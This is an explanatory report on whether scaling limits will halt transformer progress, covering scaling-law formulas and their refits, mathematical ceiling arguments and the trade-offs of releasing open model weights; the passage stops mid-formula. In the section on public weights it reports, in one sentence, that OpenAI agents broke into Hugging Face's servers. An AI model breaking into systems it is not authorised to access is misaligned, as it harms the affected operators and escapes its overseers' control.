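# Whether scaling limits will stop transformer progress, and what that means for releasing powerful models

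## What scaling is, what would count as a limit, and what it means to release a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2020, developers have made them more capable largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more text with more computing power. Some researchers think scaling is close to a limit, or that the models' design limits how capable they can become, while others expect capability to keep rising for years. Who is right matters when a company decides whether to keep a powerful model on its own servers or publish it for anyone to download. The company cannot take the model back once it has published it.

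### How a language model learns

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". After "She opened the", it has to spread the probability over "door", "letter", "window" and many other words.

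The model stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into predictions. Training starts from random weights, runs real text through the model, and adjusts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. The usual score is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The loss would be zero if the model were always certain of the right token. Some developers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (2 in the first example), so "log-perplexity" is another name for loss.

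Predicting text well draws on many skills, because text contains proofs, programs and worked calculations. A model that can do the sum, for example, can much more easily predict the last line of a calculation. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) attributes most of what OpenAI's models can do to getting better at predicting text, and says that later training draws these abilities out.

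Nearly all leading models use the same neural network design, the transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, an "attention" step lets every position in the text draw on earlier positions, so a pronoun can pick up information from the noun it stands for. A second step then processes each position separately.

### Where the computing power goes

Computing power, or compute, is measured in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for counting them. Running a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Learning from a token takes about 6N, because working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as many operations as the prediction. Training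 on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 10²³ operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 800 times as many. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

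The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers use this compute. Pretraining, the first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then adjusts the weights further. Developers may give the model good answers to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a reward strengthens the tendencies that produced better ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right.

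Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and every token takes another 2N operations. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Ten thousand tokens of such reasoning from a model of Chinchilla's size would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a public service has to run inference again for every question. Developers can often get better answers by allowing more reasoning, which is called inference scaling.

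### The general form of a scaling law

The best-known scaling laws concern pretraining. Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion weights and found that loss fell along smooth curves as model size, data and compute grew. The shape of the network hardly mattered. For a fixed number of weights, the loss varied by only a few percent between deep, narrow networks and shallow, wide ones, which is why a scaling law can get by with so few quantities. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses to a formula that researchers still use:

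L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. A and B set how large two penalties are, while a and b set how quickly the penalties shrink.

A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N weights predicts less well than an ideal predictor. B/Dᵇ is the loss added by finite training, since the model sees only a sample of text and takes a limited number of steps through it. E, the irreducible loss, is what remains when both terms reach zero. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, or how unpredictable the language itself is, which more computing power cannot reduce.

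The formula predicts ever smaller gains per unit of compute. If a were one half, a model four times as large would halve its penalty, and halving it again would take another fourfold increase. If developers enlarge only the model, the loss levels off at E + B/Dᵇ, so they have to raise N and D together to keep lowering it.

Nothing guarantees that the pattern will last. Hoffmann and colleagues use statistical theory to justify splitting the loss into three parts, but they got the numbers by fitting curves to finished training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that the relationship may break down at scales beyond current experience. So far, the equation has worked fairly well beyond the models it was first fitted to. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied it to models that fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left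 to right, and obtained similar exponents.

Nobody knows E, which is a more awkward problem. On logarithmic axes, a well-balanced series of models falls along a straight line only after one subtracts E from the loss. The raw loss flattens as it nears the floor even if the formula holds exactly, so an observer who guesses E too low will see a breakdown where there is none. OpenAI lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure of progress. It also expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger jumps in ability, but that is an extrapolation from its own models, and the scaling law has no term for ability.

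### Four meanings of a limit

People who say that AI is "hitting a wall" may mean any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

People who say scaling has a limit may mean that the formula fails, so that larger models trained on more data have a higher loss than the fitted curve predicts. Careful measurements of loss can test this. Or they may mean that the inputs run out. The curve would hold for a run ten times larger, but nobody can assemble the text, chips, electricity or money for it. The evidence for this kind of limit is mostly about supply, not the mathematics of learning.

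A different complaint is that loss keeps falling as predicted but the gains stop mattering in practice, because users cannot tell the new model from the old one or will not pay more for it. Other critics hold that a transformer of any size cannot solve certain problems, however well it predicts ordinary text. Unlike sales figures, mathematical proofs can bear on this claim.

Suppose a company sells a model that writes software and plans a successor that will take ten times the compute. The plan could fall short in four ways. First, the successor might miss its predicted loss by a wide margin, which would be a failure only of the formula if the model were still a clear improvement that the company could afford to repeat. Second, the company might run out of good code and have to cancel the run, even though loss was still falling as predicted and customers would have wanted the model. Third,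 the successor might reach the predicted loss on budget, but programmers might notice no difference. Fourth, it might meet the prediction and please programmers but still be unable to trace a program through ten thousand steps without writing anything down. In every case, the company could still improve its product without more pretraining, for example by rewarding the existing model for code that passes its tests or by giving it longer to reason.

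The claims are logically separate, but one limit can contribute to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies may cut their investment sharply if expensive models fail to earn revenue. Funding would then run out because the practical gains had run out.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, came close to the case of the unimpressed programmers. The company discontinued it even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. GPT-5 then beat it on a range of benchmarks, probably with less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI focusing on post-training, which offered better returns at the time. But Epoch also thinks GPT-5 likely took more total compute when experiments are included, so the episode is poor evidence that compute had stopped mattering. OpenAI's loss figures also show pretraining progress accelerating steeply in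 2026.

Grok 4's results are harder to explain. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any previous model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. This could mean that the practical gains from scaling are shrinking. Some observers suspect instead that xAI lacked its competitors' improvements in method, in which case the problem was specific to xAI.

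Models can also improve without any drop in loss. OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time developers turned to inference scaling and heavier reinforcement learning, although one of its four measures, an index built on the WeirdML V2 coding tests, showed no acceleration. A flat loss curve would therefore be weak evidence that AI progress had ended.

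### Ways to release a model

Whoever trains a model must decide who can use it and how. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) described six levels of access between fully closed and fully open, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) called the choice between "open" and "closed" a false dichotomy. Five options cover most of the range.

| Release choice | What outsiders can do | What the developer keeps |
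|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly; they may see announcements or products | Full control, and the only chance to study the model |
| Selected partners | Use or test the model on agreed terms | The choice of users and the power to withdraw access |
| Public service | Send requests through an app or a programming interface, and sometimes adapt the model on the developer's servers | The weights, and the power to monitor, filter, update and cut off |
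| Downloadable weights | Run, study, alter and pass on the model | Often the training data and code, plus any rights under the licence |
| Full publication | All of that, and also inspect the data and repeat the training | No technical control |

The boundaries between these types of release are less firm in practice. A developer that sends the weights to chosen partners cannot fully monitor whether they pass the files on. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Developers can also release a model in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms.

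Many models that journalists and companies call "open source" are only open-weight. Anyone can download the weights, but the developer withholds the training data or code, and the licence may restrict use, as it does for Meta's Llama models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in safety practice among the developers and jurisdictions behind such models, so readers can infer little from the label about what precautions a developer took.

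### What changes when the weights are public

When a model runs as a service, every request passes through computers that the developer or its hosts control, so the developer can look for misuse, close an account, fix a fault for all users at once, or withdraw the model. Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), CBS News credited the discovery of this use partly to Claude's closed system.

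Once a model's weights are published, people can download and copy them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the model, which deters many casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it again. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and other companies' products built on the old weights keep the flaw.

People who hold the weights can run the model without anyone else seeing their requests, which helps hospitals with confidential records and criminals alike. Hardware limits this somewhat. At two bytes per weight, a model of Chinchilla's size takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop but manageable on a rented server. People with the weights can also retrain the model cheaply, whether to improve it in a minority language or to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

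Outside researchers also benefit because they can examine a model's internal workings and test it without the developer's permission. CBS News reports that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate, because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

After a model's weights are released, people can do more with them over time through better post-training, longer reasoning and new software tools. A test on release day can therefore understate the capabilities the developer is making available. Keeping a model closed works only while its weights stay secure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no known cases of confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may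 be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Many analysts judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. The right release policy may also depend on how capable later models will be. If capability is about to level off, a model published today may be nearly as powerful as any that will follow, and society would have time to learn from its effects. If capability keeps rising, stronger models may soon make today's release unremarkable, but a policy of publishing everything would also cover those models, and small additions to risk could add up to a large one.

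## Mathematical arguments that transformers have a ceiling

Some critics of scaling argue from mathematics rather than from data or sales. They point to results on how much a transformer can compute before it writes a token, how mistakes build up over a long answer, and whether any model can avoid stating falsehoods. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach (2026) gathered several such results and concluded that "the ceiling is proved". The theorems are mostly sound, but they apply to something narrower than the systems people now use, and none gives a level of capability at which progress would stop.

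### What one pass can compute

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. A longer prompt gives every layer more positions to process in parallel but adds no layers, so the number of sequential operations is the same for a prompt of 100 tokens as for one of 100,000.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem about circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates that takes a string of bits and returns an answer, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which returns 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Majority gates let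 a circuit count in a single step, so adding up a long list of numbers is in TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass, if each number inside it has about log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to record a position in the input. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), that the proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits up. The combined circuit needs majority gates because attention averages over many positions, which requires counting, and its depth is fixed because the number of layers is fixed. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the bound to far higher precision than is practical to compute with.

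One problem that probably lies outside the class is tracking five cups in a row through a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges them, to find where each cup ends up. The order of the instructions matters, so a model can't work out the result just by counting how often each one occurs. A parallel computer can combine neighbouring instructions into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the list. Most researchers believe that no constant number of rounds is enough.

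In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open question whether TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of the input length. The bound on transformers is proved, but it takes unproved conjectures to show that the cups problem lies beyond it, or that solving systems of linear equations does, which is another of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples.

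The theorem also applies only to inputs that are "large enough", so a model may handle shorter ones easily. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports where the limit falls for small transformers, using a version of the cups task with 60 possible outcomes. Without any intermediate writing, a two-layer network kept track for about 8 instructions, a four-layer one for about 30, and an eight-layer one for about 110. Adding layers evidently raises the limit, although three small networks are too few to show how far this would go in a large model.

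Their results also show that networks do not always learn what they could compute. On a related task that a constant-depth circuit can solve, trained networks that did not write out steps got only a quarter of the long cases right, because training did not find the solution. An expressivity theorem describes what the best possible weights can compute, but training can produce much worse ones.

### What written steps add

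Merrill and Sabharwal noted that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output, as reasoning models do. A model that writes down the position of the cups after every instruction only has to apply one instruction in each pass, however long the list is.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal later worked out how much this helps. If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, it adds little or nothing. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once. This is enough to solve the cups example. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

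The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The model writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction of movement. To find the symbol now under the machine's head, the model adds up the earlier movements to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote, which is a task well suited to attention. The construction uses a slightly idealised transformer, but Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 result that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

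So a transformer with no limit on how much it writes can in principle compute whatever a computer can. The remaining limit is the amount of computation this takes, which can be large. Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. According to He and colleagues, developers cannot avoid this computation by training a model to skip the writing. They prove that on tasks like the cups, no constant-depth computation can produce the successful model's chain of reasoning, even approximately. Filler tokens do not help either, because they add positions to a layer but do not add sequential steps.

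Their small transformers, trained to write out each step, solved every list of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, erasing the reasoning of four open-weight reasoning models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model still solved a third of the problems in one pass.

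The same paper's test of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models is weaker evidence for the theorem. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of cups-style problems with four instructions and 29% with eight, compared with at most 3% without it. But without reasoning, the Qwen3 models also failed on versions of the task that one pass can in principle solve, and a theorem about very long inputs cannot explain a failure on four instructions. The theorem also cannot explain the errors the models made with their reasoning intact, which are failures of reliability.

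### Errors that compound

Reliability is the subject of the best-known argument against language models, which comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. He set it out in a 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each token from the ones before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, and the model can never get back. If the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

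(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Success falls to 50% when n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e), which is about 69 steps for an error rate of 1%.

| Error rate per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

LeCun holds the error rate fixed and concludes from the formula that long answers will drift into nonsense. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but lets the error rate fall, and argues that scaling may be worth its cost. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it lets a model finish tasks ten times as long. Which effect matters more depends on how fast developers can cut the error rate and what each further cut costs, and neither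 can be worked out from the formula.

The formula also needs strong assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in the interview. Miranda instead proposes a model that moves between being on track and off track. If it has a 1% chance of slipping at each step while on track and a 10% chance of recovering at each step while off track, it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long it runs. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test, and whether it fits depends on how often real models recover.

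Models can recover from errors much more easily when an outside tool checks their work. A coding agent can run its program, and a mathematical system can submit each step to a proof checker such as Lean. Suppose an attempt at a step fails 1% of the time, the checker catches every failure, and the model gets three attempts. Only one step in a million then fails all three, and the number of steps at which the model has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to about 693,000.

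This calculation also assumes independence, but this time the assumption favours the model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes slips in reasoning, which vary between attempts, from gaps in knowledge, which produce the same mistake every time. Retrying helps only with the slips. Many tasks also lack a reliable checker, so a system can be far more dependable at programming than at, say, business strategy.

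Arbuzov and colleagues also object that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If 90 tokens matter in a 1,000-token answer, and each has a 1% error rate, the answer is correct 40% of the time. LeCun's formula, which counts all 1,000 tokens, would give 0.004%. But if the share stays at 9% for longer answers, the success rate still falls exponentially, only more slowly. To avoid exponential decline, the number of important tokens has to grow more slowly than the length of the answer, which they hypothesise but don't measure.

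Real models can also do worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering directly made more errors after seeing their own earlier mistakes, though models that reasoned first did not. The formula is a useful warning about unchecked work, but it is hard to reconcile as a general law with the long, computer-checked proofs that AI systems produced in 2026.

### The rest of LeCun's case

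LeCun still holds this conclusion. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports that he repeated it in September 2025, and Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still called language models a dead end in July 2026. But other parts of his case do not depend on the formula.

One argument is that a language model uses the same amount of computation on every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. But a reasoning model can use more computation on a harder question by writing more tokens. In the 2024 interview, LeCun accepted that a system can generate many candidate answers and select the best, but called this "incredibly wasteful". He prefers a model that scores how well an answer fits a question, then improves an internal representation of the answer in steps before putting it into words. This is an argument about efficiency,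 and it would hold only if the alternative worked at comparable scale.

LeCun also argues that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and has taken in far more through sight than anyone that age learns from reading. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* (2026) adds his complaint that language models have no lasting memory of their experiences, and quotes him conceding that they are getting very good at writing code. Experiments can test these claims about training data and system design, but no theorem about transformers establishes them.

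### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, set out to prove that developers can never eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as true. They treat the truth as a function that gives the correct output for every input, and count any output that differs from it as a hallucination. Since no computable model can learn every computable function, they conclude that a model used as a general problem solver must hallucinate on some inputs.

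A diagonal argument shows why a result like this is possible. We can number the models and the questions, then write an answer key that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the theorem holds for any computable model, whatever its architecture, training method or data. It would therefore apply to LeCun's proposed systems as well as to transformers. The theorem doesn't establish how well a model can do on any particular subject, because its proof constructs the answer key so that the models fail. If the key is computable and fixed in advance, the program that computes it matches it perfectly.

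The theorem also does not establish how often errors occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that a model could be wrong on infinitely many possible questions that users almost never ask.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a more practical answer: a model can decline to respond. Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a failure whenever a correct answer exists, but most users would not call it a hallucination. A program that answers only from a verified table, and otherwise says "I don't know", never states a falsehood.

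An earlier theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), applies to models whose probabilities match the patterns in their training text. Post-training can deliberately break that match, for example by teaching a model to decline when it is unsure. Whether the model learns to decline depends partly on the scoring. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing never scores lower than declining.

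A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. Developers still have to find out whether a model can distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and the impossibility theorems do not help them with that.

### Whole systems and other designs

The programming model in the earlier example cannot trace a program through ten thousand steps in a single pass. If it writes down each step, it can succeed in principle, but one mistake may make the result wrong. If it can run the program, an ordinary computer does the tracing and the model only has to read the output. The theorem still holds for each pass, but it can no longer be used to predict whether the user gets the right answer.

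Memory also matters, because the proofs that transformers can imitate any computer rely on text that can grow without limit, while a real model can attend to only a fixed amount at once. A system that saves notes to files and reads them back can partly get around this restriction if it saves the right things. The proofs of a ceiling apply most strongly to products that must answer immediately, without reasoning or tools.

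In a worst-case result, a problem can count as impossible for a constant-depth circuit even if the circuit solves it for nearly all inputs. He and colleagues therefore distinguish tasks where one pass fails on some inputs from tasks where it fails on a fixed share of inputs. They do not know which group most practical tasks belong to, and they describe the ceiling for their mathematics benchmarks as unknown.

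Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer has similar limits, and developers need that parallelism to train very large models. Older recurrent networks can follow the cups because they update an internal state one token at a time, but this also makes them slow to train. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that LSTMs, a widely used recurrent design, cannot evaluate nested logical formulas, while a transformer with enough layers can.

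Newer designs mostly make models faster. According to Dubach, AI21's Jamba uses one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text, and it processes text three times as fast as Mixtral, a rival model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next also mixes layer types. These speed gains do not show that the hybrids can solve a wider class of problems. He et al. find that models which run the same layers in a loop, or revise a whole passage in rounds, stay under the single-pass ceiling if the number of rounds is fixed. If the number grows with the problem, the rounds do the same job as written reasoning.

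If a ceiling applied only to transformers, developers would have a reason to replace them or combine them with other designs, as LeCun is trying to do. The News reports that Advanced Machine Intelligence, the company he founded after leaving Meta, has raised $1.03 billion to build systems that model the physical world. If he is right about language models, progress might slow while developers rebuild their methods, but could then continue with a different design.

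## Controlled experiments on scaling

The theorems don't establish how quickly transformers improve in practice. Researchers measure this by training a series of models of different sizes, fitting a curve to their losses, and using the curve to predict the loss of a larger run. In the published experiments, loss has kept falling as models and data grew together, though each reduction required more compute than the last. The curves often predict the loss of a somewhat larger run well, but they are unreliable for predicting where the gains end.

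### The founding studies

In the best-known experiments, from 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers that were small by today's standards, with as few as 768 weights and at most 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted separate power laws for model size, data and compute. When only model size limited performance, loss was proportional to the number of weights to the power −0.076, so doubling the weights cut the loss by about 5%. The exponent was −0.095 for data when only data was limited, and −0.050 for compute when a limited amount was allocated as well as possible. The equations included no minimum loss above zero, although the team wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

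"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that such models needed far more data. They trained models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways: training each size for several lengths of time, finding the model size with the lowest loss at each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitting the formula with E, A and B. All three methods indicated that size and data should increase in roughly equal proportion.

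DeepMind's researchers traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. A model does best if the rate falls to a low value just as training ends. The earlier team had used one schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, which understated how well shorter runs could do. Most of its models were also much smaller than DeepMind's, and many had fewer than 100 million weights. DeepMind tested its new advice by training Chinchilla, which used as much compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the weights and about four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

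Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later rechecked the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the raw results, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The original constants fitted these runs badly. The original team confirmed that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before it found the best solution. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit even worse. The original constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected constants imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used.

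| | OpenAI's 2020 fit | DeepMind's 2022 fit | Epoch AI's 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | None | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.076 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent for data | 0.095 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Advice for ten times the compute | 5.5 times the weights, 1.8 times the tokens | About 3 times each | About 3 times each |

Chinchilla's broad result has held up better than its fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main conclusions hold under three different ways of counting the models' weights.

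### What the formula predicts

With DeepMind's rounded constants, the formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a size penalty of 0.08, a data penalty of 0.16 and a predicted loss of about 1.94. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times the data, would take 100 times the compute. The penalties would fall to 0.04 and 0.09, and the loss to about 1.81. The total loss would drop by only 6%, but the sum of the two penalties, which is the only part that further scaling could remove, would halve.

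With the 2024 constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the larger model, with a floor of 1.82. The original formula predicts that 100 times the compute would bring the loss slightly below that floor, which no amount of compute could reach under the corrected formula.

If a developer balances size and data, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −ab/(a + b), a relation that *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also uses. With exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 this comes to about 0.15, so halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. Under the 2020 compute exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. Applying both laws to a model that starts at Chinchilla's predicted loss shows how far apart they are:

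| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss with a floor of 1.69 | Reducible part of that loss | Loss with no floor and an exponent of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 0.12 | 1.54 |
| 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.06 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Much of the difference between the exponents comes from the floor. If the 2022 formula is exactly right, models with about a billion weights and 20 billion training tokens, near the top of the range in the 2020 study, have a loss of 2.58, of which 0.89 is reducible. The reducible part shrinks with an exponent of 0.15, but it is only about a third of the total, so someone who ignores the floor would measure an exponent of about 0.05. The close match with the 2020 figure is partly luck, since the two teams used different text and counted weights differently.

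Later evidence favours including a floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compared the two forms on Pythia, a family of open-weight models. Despite its alarming exponent, the power law without a floor was too optimistic about large models. When fitted to the smaller models, it predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the model with 12 billion weights. Adding a floor cut the average error in predicting results on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, from 22% to 6% for standard Pythia and from 22% to 10% for a version trained on text with duplicates removed.

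### Whether small exponents amount to a wall

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from the 2020 exponents that if accuracy is one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely consider such a problem tractable. Ord does not dispute that the trend is smooth, and calls it "poor but predictable scaling".

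Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compared language models with scientific simulations. They used a generous exponent of 0.1, which means that halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. A Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, needs only four times as many samples to halve its error, and a standard grid method in one dimension needs about 1.4 times as many points. They concluded that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science with a reasonable amount of resources.

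One weakness of the comparison is that a language model's loss, unlike the error of a good simulation, cannot approach zero. If the entropy of text is 1.69, no amount of compute will halve a loss of 1.94. Coveney and Succi caution that loss is not a true measure of error. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said it takes a millionfold increase in compute to halve "the amount of this error that's remaining". But on a curve with a floor, halving the remaining reducible error takes roughly a hundredfold increase.

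Ord also takes the bend in Chinchilla's loss curve on logarithmic axes as a sign of even worse scaling than a power law, but the loss floor alone would produce such a bend.

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answered the objection about the floor, which they call a pedestal. They show that once the floor is a substantial share of the loss, the exponent of the total loss becomes small whatever the underlying exponent is, and they argue that large models are well inside this range. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support their conclusion. The exponent of the total becomes small because little reducible loss is left, which doesn't mean that the remainder is hard to remove. A model at the floor would have an exponent of zero and nothing more to learn from predicting that text.

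A second argument relies on a theory that the exponent is about four divided by the number of independent dimensions needed to describe the data. Above 40 dimensions, the exponent would be below 0.1. An exponent of 0.34 would correspond to about 12 dimensions, so testing the theory against language models also depends on where one sets the floor.

The argument is still right that large improvements require a great deal of compute. Cutting Chinchilla's reducible loss to an eighth would take about a million times its compute, which is more than a thousand times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed. Forethought cites Epoch AI estimates that compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Combined, these increase effective compute twelvefold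 a year, so a hundredfold increase takes less than two years. Ord replies that better algorithms lower the starting compute requirement without changing the exponent, which is true but matters less if algorithms keep improving.

Whether the extra accuracy is worth the expense depends on what it makes possible. Ord accepts that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. Small exponents show that progress by scaling alone is expensive, but they do not identify a point at which it stops.

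### Repeating the data

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. If good text runs short, developers can train on the same text for several complete passes, called epochs. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion weights, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. Their largest model, trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs, finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

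To describe how repetition loses value, they replaced D in the formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + UR*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

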